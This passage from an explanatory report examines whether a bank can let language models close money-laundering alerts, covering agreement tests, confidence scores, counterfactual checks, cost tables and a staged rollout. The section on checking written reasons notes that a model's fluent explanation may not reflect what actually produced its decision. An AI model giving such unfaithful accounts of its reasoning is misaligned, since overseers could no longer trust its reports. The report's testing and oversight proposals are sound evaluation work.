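This test has a serious flaw when applied to ordinary alerts, because the model that closes everything would pass. The model does worse than a given reviewer only when all three reviewers escalate, which happens on about 6.0% of the invented alerts. It does better when that reviewer is the only one to escalate, which happens on about 4.4%. The difference of 1.6 points is well within the 20-point allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced answers. A bank with a reference set can also run the test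 on the reportable cases alone, where the same model falls short by 48 points and fails.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that suits banks better because it doesn't need the same people to judge every case. The test repeatedly draws three human decisions per case, replaces one with the language model's, and compares the agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The model that closes every alert would fail, because agreement on the invented alerts would drop from 0.49 to 0.21 and the largest permitted drop is about 0.05.

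About 100 cases are often enough for the test, though yes-or-no decisions need more. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about money laundering, and the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings. On one dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because an uninformative model can then start to pass.

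The invented language model, with its sensitivity of 70%, would pass even this test, because agreement stays almost the same when it replaces a reviewer. Failing an agreement test is a good reason to reject a language model, but passing one does not make up for poor sensitivity on the reference set.

### Checking its confidence, reasons and closures

A language model can give a confidence score with each decision, and a bank might have people review the closures with the lowest scores. This works only if the mistakes are concentrated there. In the invented review band, the language model closes about 2,331 alerts, of which about 53 are reportable. If the least confident fifth of its closures contained 30 of the 53, a person should read that fifth. If it contained only 10 or 11, choosing files by confidence would be no better than choosing them at random. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, most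 of the models' scores on difficult pairs were close to 0 or 100, so people reviewing only the scores in between would have seen few cases.

The written reason should be tested separately, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses counterfactual checks, which change one fact to test whether the decision and the reason change sensibly. If the language model closed the café owner's alert because he banks similar sums every summer, deleting the earlier summers' deposits from the file should lead it to escalate, or at least to give another reason. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the color of his shopfront, should make no difference.

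Because many errors are errors of judgment, a second language model may help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for computer-security alerts in which one agent forms a conclusion, another challenges it using the retrieved evidence, and a third decides. A bank would have to test the whole arrangement, since related models may make the same mistakes.

Once the language model is in use, senior staff should re-review a random share of its closures without seeing its decision or reason, because people tend to defer to automated decisions (automation bias). About 2.3% of the model's closures in the review band are reportable, so a sample of 300 would contain about seven such cases. Finding 15 would be a clear warning. But it would take about 2,300 re-reviews, nearly a month's closures, to distinguish 2.3% from the 1.6% rate among alerts closed by people,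 so a small sample will not reveal a modest decline in the model's performance.

The bank has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the bank changes its instructions to the model. New versions arrive quickly. PYMNTS describes GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as new releases, and neither is among the five models that Randall names.

### Automatic closure or a person on every file

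Supporters of automatic closure first point out that the language model would relieve the invented bank's staff of about 2,500 reviews a month, or 830 hours of work. They add that afternoon tiredness and fear of blame wouldn't affect its decisions. It can also leave fuller records than a hurried reviewer. Bretton AI's *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* argues that each decision should come with a log of the risk factors considered and how they influenced the result.

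The benchmark weakens the argument about records, since most attempts failed its documentation standard. Consistency is also less certain than it sounds. In the test that The Decoder reports, bankers accepted 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs as a useful starting point, but only 13% when they required three consistent runs. A consistent mistake can also be worse than an occasional one. If one of the invented bank's roughly seven first reviewers for the band accepts forged invoices, about a seventh of the alerts are exposed, but if the language model accepts them, every alert in the band is exposed. A launderer who discovers this can then use the same trick every week.

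Keeping a person involved in every closure also gives the bank someone accountable for it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that a bank should be able to name the individual accountable for each AI agent's performance, not just a committee. In The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*, a principal at the accounting firm that validated Bretton's agents praises features including "mandatory human review before final decisions".

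Whether that review is worth paying for depends on how independent it is. The next table applies the same invented costs as before to the 2,500 alerts in the review band.

| Who decides | Reportable cases missed | Monthly cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 35 | $347,000 |
| Language model only | 53 | $284,000 |
| Language model, then a person who judges each closure independently | 11 | $236,000 |
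| Language model, then a person who catches 54% of its wrong closures | 24 | $304,000 |

Using the language model alone costs the bank less than using people, even though it misses 18 more reportable cases, because it saves so much staff time. That should make a board uneasy, since the bank keeps the savings while victims bear much of the harm. The best result comes from having a person judge every closed file without knowing the model's decision, provided that the person and the model make mistakes independently.

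The last row uses the 54% from Bono's phishing trial, where analysts could see the AI's verdict. A reviewer who takes the full 20 minutes and then mostly agrees with the language model costs more than she saves. But if the written reason halved her reading time, the monthly cost would fall to about $246,000 and her review would be worthwhile. A bank can settle this by measuring her speed and the share of wrong closures she catches.

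A less drastic option is to have the language model only write explanations of alerts and leave every decision to people. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use in which three analysts received alerts with a written account of the red flags and evidence. In feedback sessions, the analysts said the accounts made triage easier and helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. However, a misleading account could do the most harm at that early stage, and the analysts' opinions can't show whether they missed fewer cases.

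### Evidence for moving to automatic closure

The bank can use different arrangements for different scores within the review band. As with second readers, an independent human check of an alert the language model has closed is worthwhile only if the original score was high enough, and the minimum score rises with the model's sensitivity.

| Language model's sensitivity | Automatic closure is cheaper below a score of |
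|---|---|
| 70% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 95% | 26% |

If the language model's sensitivity is 70%, a person should check nearly every alert it closes in the review band, which starts at 5%. If its sensitivity is 95%, the bank could let it close alerts automatically throughout the band. These thresholds assume that the false-escalation rate is 2% and that a missed case costs $5,000, so they would be lower for customers whose crimes do more harm.

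The bank should use the lower end of the sensitivity range that its test supports. If the language model catches 90 of 100 reportable cases in the reference set, its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%, which justifies automatic closure only up to a score of about 9%, not 15%. More settled cases would narrow the range. The main expense would be having experts settle the answers, since running the language model on the cases costs almost nothing.

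The move could then go in stages:

1. For three months, the language model decides every alert in the review band, but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. The bank compares them with the reviewers' decisions, and investigators settle the disagreements and a random sample of joint closures.
2. The language model starts work on cases below the lower cut-off, where it adds reviews without replacing any.
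3. People check every closure in the review band, with the decision hidden. The bank counts how many reportable cases they recover.
4. If the results support it, the bank allows automatic closure below the score in the table. Cases with ten or more counterparties stay with people until the language model has passed a separate test on them.
5. A random sample of closures continues. If the sample turns up twice as many reportable cases as expected, or the supplier changes the model, people go back to checking every closure until the bank has found the cause and repeated the tests.

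The published results don't justify moving any general-purpose language model to the fourth stage. The best model in the benchmark failed more than half of its cases, and most of the models erred mainly by failing to escalate cases that needed it. A bank's own system might do better because it can combine a language model with fixed rules and the bank's full records, but the bank would have to show this on its own alerts.
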